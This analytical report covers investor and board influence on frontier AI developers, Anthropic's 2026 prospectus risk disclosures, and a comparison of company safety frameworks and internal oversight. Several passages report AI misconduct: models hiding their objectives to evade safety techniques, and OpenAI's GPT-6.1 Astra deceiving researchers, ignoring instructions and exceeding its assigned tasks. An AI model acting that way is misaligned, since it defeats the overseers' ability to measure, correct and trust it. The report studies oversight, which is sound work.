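Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon fund much of their AI work from their own profits, so no venture firm can threaten to withhold the next round. Their shareholders can instead propose a resolution for the annual meeting. Most such resolutions in the United States are advisory, and they usually ask for a report. The first AI proposals at these companies all failed, by varying margins:

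| Meeting | What the proposal requested | Support | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | A report on misinformation from generative AI | About 21% | No single holder |
| Meta, May 2024 | The same | About 17% | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | A board committee on AI | About 10% | No single holder |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | A report on misinformation from generative AI | About 18% | Two founders, with just over half |
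| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on the sources of AI training data | About 36% | No single holder |

The percentages are hard to compare because some companies give insiders extra votes. At Meta, Zuckerberg's special shares carry ten votes each. If he controls 61% of the votes and opposes a proposal, it can get at most 39% and will fail even if every other shareholder backs it. The 17% at Meta therefore means that at least two-fifths of the votes outside his control (17 ÷ 39) went to the proposal, a better result than the 36% at Microsoft.

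If insiders with 40% of the votes oppose a proposal, it needs five-sixths of the remaining votes to pass. If they hold more than 50%, it can't pass without their support. After Anthropic's listing, most proposals there will need the support of a company owned by Anthropic's co-founders, which will hold 50.1% of the votes according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Outside investors at Microsoft and Amazon had enough votes to win but mostly voted no, so insider control doesn't explain those results. Large fund managers often side with the board, especially if the company can point to a report it already publishes. A 36% vote in favor may still persuade managers to publish more, because a board wants to avoid stronger opposition the next year.

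Shareholders now find it harder to get a proposal onto the ballot. In November 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, said they would stop ruling on most company requests to exclude proposals in the coming season. Companies could then exclude a proposal on their own judgment, and a shareholder who disagreed would have to go to court.

Investors can also approach companies together without a vote. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks large companies on their effects on society, runs a coalition of investors that asks technology companies to publish principles for ethical AI and explain how they apply them. When the work began, only about a quarter of the 200 large technology companies the Alliance assessed had published such principles. The request is useful for a company that has never thought about the subject, but adds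 little for frontier developers, which already publish a great deal about their principles.

### OpenAI's board and its investors

In November 2023, OpenAI's board tried to remove a chief executive whom the company's investors wanted to keep. OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Investors put their money into the subsidiary, and OpenAI had told them it would be wise to view that money "in the spirit of a donation". Only the non-profit's directors could choose the chief executive, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

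On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft learned of the decision shortly before the public did. Several investors pressed for his return over the weekend, and Vinod Khosla, an early backer, said publicly that his firm would support Altman in whatever he did next. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who wanted to follow him.

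More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Many had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board, and Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up the next year.

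The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no investor could outvote them. But they couldn't run OpenAI without its staff, and Microsoft both supplied the computing power OpenAI depended on and offered to hire the staff. Investors alone might well have failed to get Altman reinstated. If most employees had supported the board, few would have accepted Microsoft's offer, and the investments would have amounted to the kind of donation OpenAI had described.

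It is less clear that the investors defeated an attempt to make AI safer. Some of them certainly saw it that way. *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) described Andreessen as furious at the AI "doomer" movement. However, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety. The episode is still good evidence of the investors' power, and a future board that did want to stop a dangerous project could face the same coalition.

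### What a stock listing does to safety statements

Selling shares to the public makes it much riskier for a company to get some of its safety claims wrong. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over an important false statement or omission in the registration document, without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. The company's directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable unless they investigated properly, so they too have a reason to check the text.

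Anthropic filed its registration document on 26 October 2026. Of its 335 pages, 93 deal with risks to investors, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. They contain about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public, as Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that:

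- its models could develop faster than it can put safety measures in place
- a misaligned model could undermine its safety research, because Claude now does a growing share of that work
- the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident
- its position on safety could bring "political backlash", a warning that Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, highlighted.

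Some of the statements in Anthropic's S-1 filing describe the present. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that this might reduce its ability to measure whether they are aligned with its intentions. A company could publish the same statement in a blog post and quietly delete it later, but if Anthropic knew of something much worse and left it out of the filing, shareholders who lost money could sue.

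A shareholder lawsuit can depend on whether a company described a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened. In 2018, Google found a flaw in its social network Google+ that had exposed users' data. Its parent company, Alphabet, didn't mention the flaw in its next quarterly reports and told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let shareholders pursue the case in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. An AI developer would risk a similar lawsuit if it discovered a serious break-in by its own model but kept telling investors only that break-ins were possible.

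Long risk warnings also protect the company that writes them. An investor who read that AI might cause a catastrophe will find it hard to claim surprise if one happens, so lawyers tend to list every risk. The SEC doesn't vouch for the contents, as the filing's cover states. Vague statements of good intentions are also hard to sue over, because courts often decide that no reasonable investor would rely on them.

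Securities law protects people who lose money on a company's shares, but not most of the people an AI accident would hurt. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic lists harms to society only as possible costs to itself. He found one passing reference to people relying too much on AI and none to workers losing their skills. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harms to everyone else. Chakravorti has an interest in the idea because he runs a register of such harms, but he is right about the omission. The statement would need its own legal duty and penalty, because a securities suit compensates only investors.

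Disclosure can also discourage candour. Anthropic warned that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A developer must include important risks in a registration document, but it can easily reduce its exposure to litigation by saying less elsewhere.

### Whether investors want caution or speed

RIL and its supporters argue that safety and returns go together, because customers avoid products they don't trust. A partner at Lux Capital told Axios that his firm wanted people to adopt AI broadly, which required them to feel comfortable with it. This argument is convincing for Wardnote, because hospitals ask a lot of questions before they buy, and one death from an unrecorded allergy could put the company out of business.

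The argument is weaker when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. Suppose a venture firm's stake in a frontier developer will be worth $1 billion if the developer wins its market and nothing otherwise. Careful development gives the developer a 5% chance of winning, while faster development gives it an 8% chance but adds a 2% chance of an accident that costs other people $5 billion. Faster development therefore raises the expected value of the stake from $50 million to $80 million and imposes an expected loss of $100 million on other people. The venture firm can't lose more than it invested, so its calculation includes hardly any of that loss.

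Pension funds have more financial reason than venture fund managers to want caution in AI development. They own shares in thousands of companies, and an accident that shut down banks or power stations would damage many of them at once. But pension funds are far removed from decisions about how AI is developed. According to ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs*, institutions that invest in venture funds tend to rely on the fund managers' knowledge of AI and admit that they can't properly evaluate the managers. They therefore depend on managers who have a stronger reason to want speed.

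Anthropic's fundraising suggests that public warnings of catastrophe don't deter investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion, after years of warning that AI might be extremely dangerous. Some of its investors may have chosen it because they consider it the safest developer, which would support RIL's argument.

Anthropic's investors are mostly buying a plan to move quickly. Mowshowitz puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and describes its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, because it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. He also thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, despite its long warnings. By his account, it would slow down only if the whole industry did. A shareholder who wanted it to slow down alone would have to persuade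 the founders to vote to give up the strategy in the company's prospectus.

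## Companies' published safety frameworks

Anthropic's prospectus lists the dangers of its models, but its plan for handling a dangerous model is in a separate public document, its safety framework. A framework consists mostly of if-then rules, which require the company to take certain precautions before going further if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meta and xAI published theirs in 2025, after promising in Seoul to write them. Each company judges for itself whether a model has triggered its rules.

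### One danger from start to finish

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, contains more numbers than its main rivals' frameworks, so it makes a good example. Suppose Meta has trained a new model and wants to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

1. Choose the harms: Meta includes a harm only if it is plausible and catastrophic, if nobody could already cause it without general-purpose AI, and if its effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy. One harm on the list is the spread of known biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skills.
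2. Set the thresholds: a model is "high" risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to such an attack. It is "critical" if just continuing to develop it could do so. A model is also critical if its release would make an otherwise impossible attack possible and Meta has no way to reduce that risk.
3. Test the model: evaluators use a version without safeguards, as government testers often do. They can combine automated questions with experts' attempts to misuse the model and studies of how much it helps people. If Meta might release the weights, it also gives the model extra training in the subject, as an outsider could.
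4. Compare the result with the threshold: where possible, evaluators set the model's results beside those of human experts. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then rate the model. Suppose it coaches beginners through laboratory problems as well as a specialist would, and they rate it high.
5. Apply safeguards: Meta trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds filters. As an example of what it would accept, it gives a score on BioTIER, a test from SecureBio. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time against typical jailbreaks.
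6. Decide on release: either official can ask for more tests, require better safeguards or approve the model. Meta publishes a report on its tests and reasoning when it releases the model.
7. Revise the document: Meta does this at least once a year and lists what it changed.

On 1,000 dangerous questions, the minimum in step five would allow 200 unsafe answers to someone who asks directly and 600 to someone who uses jailbreaks. One unsafe answer is far from enough to build a weapon, and Meta may require higher scores from more capable models. But a 40% minimum against jailbreaks still seems low for a safeguard that is supposed to reduce a model's risk from high to moderate, since an attacker can keep rephrasing a question until the model answers it. Outsiders can at least raise this objection because Meta published the number.

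The rating in step four is harder to challenge because Meta has no fixed set of tests for every model, and no score in biology that automatically makes a model high risk. Its rules on hacking are stricter. If a model solves at least 75% of the simple challenges in any category, with ten tries at each, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and can't deploy it until it has taken harder tests.

### OpenAI's Astra reaches a threshold

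In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its top threshold for the first time. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

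OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It also began monitoring Astra's reasoning for risky actions whenever the model worked as an agent, even during training. This monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards for the release.

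This is decent evidence that a framework can affect development. OpenAI had defined the Critical level well before it had a model that might reach it, so its managers could not easily argue afterwards that Astra's abilities were nothing special. However, the Hugging Face breach only weeks earlier would have been a good reason to tighten security even without a framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both events as reasons for the new safeguards.

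OpenAI's 2025 framework also requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, but doesn't define that standard. OpenAI therefore worked out the requirements in the same weeks that it was deciding whether its work on Astra met them. By 18 August it was also rewriting the framework.

### The five frameworks compared

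The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April, and xAI (2026) issued its framework on 30 June. For OpenAI, the table uses the April 2025 text that the company applied to Astra.

| Company and version | Dangers covered | Thresholds | Who decides | Promise to stop | What it publishes |
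|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned models; automated research | Descriptions of what a model could do, with numbers only for automated research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Only for models that automate AI research, and only if rivals are far behind or have strong safeguards | A risk report every three to six months; safety goals; changes to the policy |
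| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; self-improving AI | High and Critical | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Halts development at Critical until it has specified safeguards; may relax them if a rival does | Test findings with each frontier release |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | "Critical" levels for each misuse danger and for AI research; some lower "tracked" levels | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Holds back a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable, which depends partly on rivals' models | The framework and its changes; aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated dangers |
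| Meta, April 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; hacking; loss of control | Moderate, high and critical, with some test scores | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Holds back a release, or development at critical, until safeguards reduce the risk | A report with each frontier release; changes to the framework |
| xAI, June 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; manipulation | None defined | Nobody named | Proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable | The framework; no promise to publish test results |

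Four of the five companies have almost the same threshold for biological weapons. Anthropic's covers models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI refers to novices with a basic technical background, Meta to people with low or moderate skills, and Google DeepMind to groups with low to medium resources.

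Anthropic's framework has no threshold for hacking. In April, the company kept Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at hacking. This was one of the clearest cases of a developer holding back a model, but the framework's thresholds didn't require it.

xAI's document has become less specific. xAI (2025) included quantitative thresholds in the previous version, from December 2025. Its framework earlier that year allowed the release of a model that lied less than half the time on a test called MASK. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critic on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risks from misaligned models. If so, dropping the number was no great loss, but xAI didn't replace it with a better one. Meta gives a MASK score as an example of its own criteria, so the same objection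 applies to Meta.

Two sentences in xAI's text about accepting leftover risk also appear word for word in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and Europe. The sentences mention reviewing "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI defines those tiers for most of its categories, but xAI doesn't define any.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that eight included conditions for halting development. Anthropic and Meta, two of the eight, have since rewritten those conditions. According to Meta's list of changes, its instruction for a critical model changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

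Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version of its safety framework "more rigorous", and in some ways it is. A model used to count as dangerous if it would uniquely enable an attack, but now it only has to contribute substantially, so more models should qualify. Meta also still forbids further work on a critical model until the risk is acceptable. But Meta promises to protect such a model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". It doesn't qualify its promise for high-risk models in this way, although they are less dangerous and should need less protection.

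### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Its old *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed temporary measures that gave the same assurance if a model crossed a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. If those measures were not good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from customers, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

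A footnote made an exception to the promise. If a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, but it would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with two lists, one of what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic hopes to promote the measures on the second list by example and by lobbying, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

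Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ a lot from its own plans when it comes to the worst biological weapons. One threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to create a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse. For the industry, Anthropic recommends safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat. That probably means security around the fourth of five levels on a scale from RAND, a research institute. Anthropic itself plans to cover more kinds of request with protections at least as strong as those it already uses for less dangerous models, and to advise policymakers.

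Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures. It will then wait until its own are at least as good.

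Neither promise covers the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. The promises also don't apply to a model that can help with biological weapons but can't automate AI research, because "highly capable" refers only to models that can automate AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation doubles the pace of AI progress. If a normal year brings improvements equivalent to 9 times as much computing power, two years' progress in one year would be equivalent to 81 times as much (9 × 9).

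In July, Anthropic chose the less demanding option for a difficult case. A model doesn't qualify if AI tools are dramatically speeding up research but other factors are slowing it down, so that overall progress is steady.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was the collective action problem. In the earlier example, developer A did worst when it kept its promise and B cut corners. Anthropic argued that the public could also lose, because a careful developer that paused would give up its safety research and influence while "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and now prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe.

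The new policy did add some checks. Anthropic has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits justify those risks. It also publishes its safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments". In April, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met two of these goals.

The argument against pausing alone is reasonable, but it depends on two assumptions that are hard to test. The first is that a pause would not persuade anyone else to slow down. If a leading developer publicly halted and explained the danger it had found, that might well influence legislators more than another report would. The second is that Anthropic makes the race safer by staying in it, even though its progress also pushes rivals to move faster. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic promised to hold back any model it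 could not make safe enough.

### The reaction to the change

In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". The commenter argued that if Anthropic had always meant to pause only when others did, it could have said so from the start. The footnote about rivals weakens this criticism a little, though few people would have taken a footnote to be the real policy.

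Another argument for the new text is that it is more honest. If Anthropic was never going to pause alone, the old promise gave governments and the public false confidence, and it was better to remove it in February than during an emergency. But that would also mean the company had spent more than two years getting credit for a promise it would not have kept.

Criticism grew on 18 November, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public about three weeks earlier. The signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the February change. Signers included the computer scientist Judea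 Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Max Tegmark and some people who want faster AI development. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November in its newsletter, *AISN #86*.

Anthropic's documents give the accusation some support. Its policy treats automated AI research as one of the most dangerous thresholds, yet by Mowshowitz's account its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. But other leading developers are competing to do the same, and xAI commits to far less in its framework than Anthropic does. The accusation is more convincing as a complaint about the gap between what Anthropic says and does than as a reason to trust Anthropic's competitors.

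In its policy, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even in situations that its formal promises don't cover. In September, Amodei called on all the leading companies to slow down, which fits the argument that restraint works only if everyone takes part. Neither statement lets outsiders predict when Anthropic would stop unilaterally.

### When a competitor is less careful

Ten months before Anthropic's change, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* (2025) highlighted the clause. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to first confirm that the risks have really changed and that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. OpenAI must also announce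 the reduction and remain more protective than its rival.

Google DeepMind can take competitors into account in an ordinary release decision. If similarly capable models are already public and have few safeguards, its reviewers may conclude that one more model adds little risk. They may also accept weaker security than the framework recommends if it at least matches what other developers use for similar models. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind doesn't promise to announce when it has relied on a competitor's weak protections.

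At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies already create, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to adopt a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost. Meta's and xAI's frameworks have no comparable clause about relaxing safeguards.

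These clauses have a valid basis, because strict safeguards on one company's model may prevent very little if a terrorist can already get the same help from another company's. But suppose five developers have models that could help with an attack, and only one has weak safeguards. Each of the other four can truthfully argue that the attacker would use the poorly safeguarded model anyway. If all four then relax their safeguards, the attacker has five models to choose from, and strengthening the first model's safeguards no longer helps much.

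The companies set their thresholds for biological weapons against a fixed baseline, so a new model doesn't look harmless just because last month's models were dangerous too. Google DeepMind compares a model's help with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. Meta considers only harms that nobody could cause without general-purpose AI. Anthropic suggests the best models of 2023 as a baseline for its threshold on new weapons. The clauses about competitors, however, bring back a moving baseline when a company decides which safeguards are enough.

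OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must stay stronger than a weaker rival's still allows a race down to just above that rival's level. The rival could be a company with no safety framework.

### Which promises outsiders can test

Companies' safety frameworks mix firm promises with hopes, often in the same paragraph. A useful way to distinguish them is to ask whether anyone outside the company could tell if it had failed to do what it said.

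| Commitment | Could an outsider tell if the company broke it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months | Yes, from the dates |
| Meta publishes a report with each new frontier release | Yes, though Meta decides which models count as frontier |
| OpenAI announces any relaxation of safeguards because of a competitor | Only if the weaker safeguards become visible in some other way |
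| Anthropic gives an unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees | Only if employees speak up |
| Google DeepMind prepares a written safety argument before releasing a model at a critical level | Not unless Google publishes the argument or an insider reveals that there was none |
| xAI proceeds only if the risks are acceptable | No, because xAI decides what is acceptable |
| Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases | No |

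The easiest commitments to test are about paperwork. They have some value, because a company will find it harder to ignore a problem if it has to publish its reasoning every few months. But a developer could keep every testable promise in the table and still release a model that most experts considered too dangerous.

Meta's refusal scores come closest to a testable promise about safety itself. An outside group with the same questions and jailbreaks could run them on the released model and compare its results with Meta's, but Meta calls the figures illustrative and reserves the right to change the tests.

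Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can ask for a review in other cases. Each year, an outside party separately checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

### Why publication still limits a company

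Anthropic can change its policy with the approval of its board, after consulting the trust. It has to publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it could cross a threshold and abolish it the same day. But customers and regulators would see the change, which would make it much more embarrassing than changing a private rule. The February revision did some damage to Anthropic's reputation, even though no particular model depended on it.

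Publishing a framework also lets critics quote its exact wording. Outsiders know that Meta's instruction for critical models was once "Stop" because the company published its framework. Consumer regulators or shareholders can take action against a company that falsely claims to have followed its framework, and some laws now require large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

Specific promises can lead a company to report its own lapses. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and that some tests had not used basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. If it had promised only "regular" testing, it would have had no lapse to report. Anthropic responded partly by relaxing the rule, extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It had also promised that its tests would leave a safety margin for future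 growth in a model's abilities. One set of tests was not designed to do this, and Anthropic removed the fixed margin from its new policy.

Companies may learn from such episodes to promise less, since a precise framework can embarrass them every time a model is tested, whereas a vague one draws only brief criticism when it is published. xAI's removal of numbers from its framework fits this pattern, but Meta added numbers to its own in 2026.

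Publishing a safety framework does little about a breach that stays secret. The public sees a redacted report, and a company can describe a borderline test result in a flattering way without lying. Employees who have seen the full results are much better placed to object.

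## Risk teams, boards and staff reporting inside the companies

An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release can usually only object. The safety frameworks leave the decision to senior managers, such as Anthropic's chief executive or Meta's Chief AI Officer, who also want to launch products on time. Banks have had a similar problem for much longer, because traders earn money from the risks they take. Banks usually have separate staff check those risks.

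### Three lines of defence

Banks call this arrangement the three lines of defence. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out who would fill each role at an AI company:

- **The staff who run the work** build the product and manage its risks from day to day. At a frontier developer, these are the researchers and engineers, their team leaders, and ultimately the executive in charge of research or products.
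- **A risk function** advises those staff, monitors them and challenges what they do. It includes risk managers and lawyers, ideally with a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and a committee of the board.
- **Internal audit** checks whether the other two groups are doing their jobs. It is a permanent unit inside the company, but it reports to the board and stays independent of managers.

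Boards need internal audit because most directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from the executives they are supposed to oversee. An outside auditor can also inform them, but may lack context or access to the most sensitive information, and assesses the company only at a single point in time.

Schuett advises developers against making their safety researchers the risk function, partly because such teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. Many safety researchers also work on the models they would have to judge.

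The three lines model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–08. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In 2022 Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or the AI laboratories followed it. The big companies had internal audit teams, but these often neglected the harm AI could do to society, and the laboratories usually had no such team. The White House Accord now calls for a similar arrangement at six companies, with internal checkers and a board committee.

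There is little evidence that the arrangement reduces risk, and Schuett found no high-quality study of the question. In a survey of 37 German multinationals, managers of internally audited business units reported a larger drop in risk than managers of other units, but the survey measured only their perceptions. Critics of the model also argue that when several groups are responsible for a risk, each may assume that another is dealing with it.

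Schuett (2023) recommends internal audit in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, but warns that it slows work down and that senior managers can capture it. Internal audit also depends on auditors who can recognise a bad practice. This is a serious limit in AI, because few people can judge whether a test for deception is any good, and most of them already work for developers or their evaluators.

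*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out the other choices a company has to make when it sets up internal audit: what the auditors examine, how much technical information they see, whether they are employees or outsiders, and how often they audit. Outsiders are more independent, but each one is another person who could leak details of a model. An annual audit would come too late for many of the releases it was meant to improve.

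### One model's path to release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model didn't follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

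Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model with results like these would go through roughly the following steps, and each of them can fail:

1. Researchers test the model. They can miss a problem if the tests are too short, if nobody watches what the model does during them, or if the model behaves better because it recognises a test.
2. Safety staff challenge the results. They may see only what the research team chooses to show them, which is an old complaint about risk functions in banks.
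3. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own staff, recommends what to do. The company's leaders can reject its advice.
4. The leaders decide. They have to weigh safety against revenue and a launch date that they may have set themselves.
5. A safety committee of the board can overrule them, but only if it hears about the problem in time. Most of its information comes from the managers it oversees.
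6. Internal audit, if the company has a unit that covers AI, later checks whether everyone followed the process. This could improve the next release but comes too late for this one.

We can't tell from the outcome alone which of these checks stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. It is still good evidence that OpenAI can hold back a nearly finished model when the tests go badly. But the decision came only two months after the company disclosed the Hugging Face breach, when another incident would have been very damaging. Holding back a model would be harder if the test results were ambiguous, there had been no recent breach, and a rival's model was already on sale.

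According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president in July, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improving AI all report to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety.

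As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team*, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks. The two accounts disagree mainly about whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team.

Safety staff who work closely with researchers may notice problems earlier and understand them better. However, OpenAI's merger creates much the same difficulty as putting a bank's risk managers under the head of trading. Banks do not normally do this, because people find it hard to challenge a manager who also wants the deal to go ahead.

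### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI finished restructuring its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can replace them. The foundation held only about a quarter of the shares at the time, so its control comes from special voting rights.

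Some of the rules come from an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to be satisfied before OpenAI could restructure. Under the agreement, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), describes this power as the final say over new models, including Astra, which OpenAI released in early September. When deciding on safety matters, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

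Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Under the agreement, he attends the business's board meetings as an observer, not a director. This gives him some distance from commercial decisions, but nearly all the other directors sat on both the business's board and the foundation's board at the time of the restructuring. If the two boards disagreed about a model, many of the same people would be on both sides.

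Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He had helped develop one of the main methods of training chatbots while working at OpenAI, and later founded a centre that studies whether models could threaten their makers. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment makes it more likely that the committee will understand a worrying test result and take it seriously.

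Christiano also thinks the world should judge developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee is hard to judge this way. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents by the time Christiano joined, and OpenAI did not answer journalists' questions about his position. Unless the committee publishes its decisions, outsiders can't tell whether it often demands changes or nearly always agrees with managers.

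The agreement behind these powers might also change. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable valuation.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no board committee there has a comparable published power to halt a release. Its main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a single Class T share that pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove most of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original plan, under which the trust would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three.

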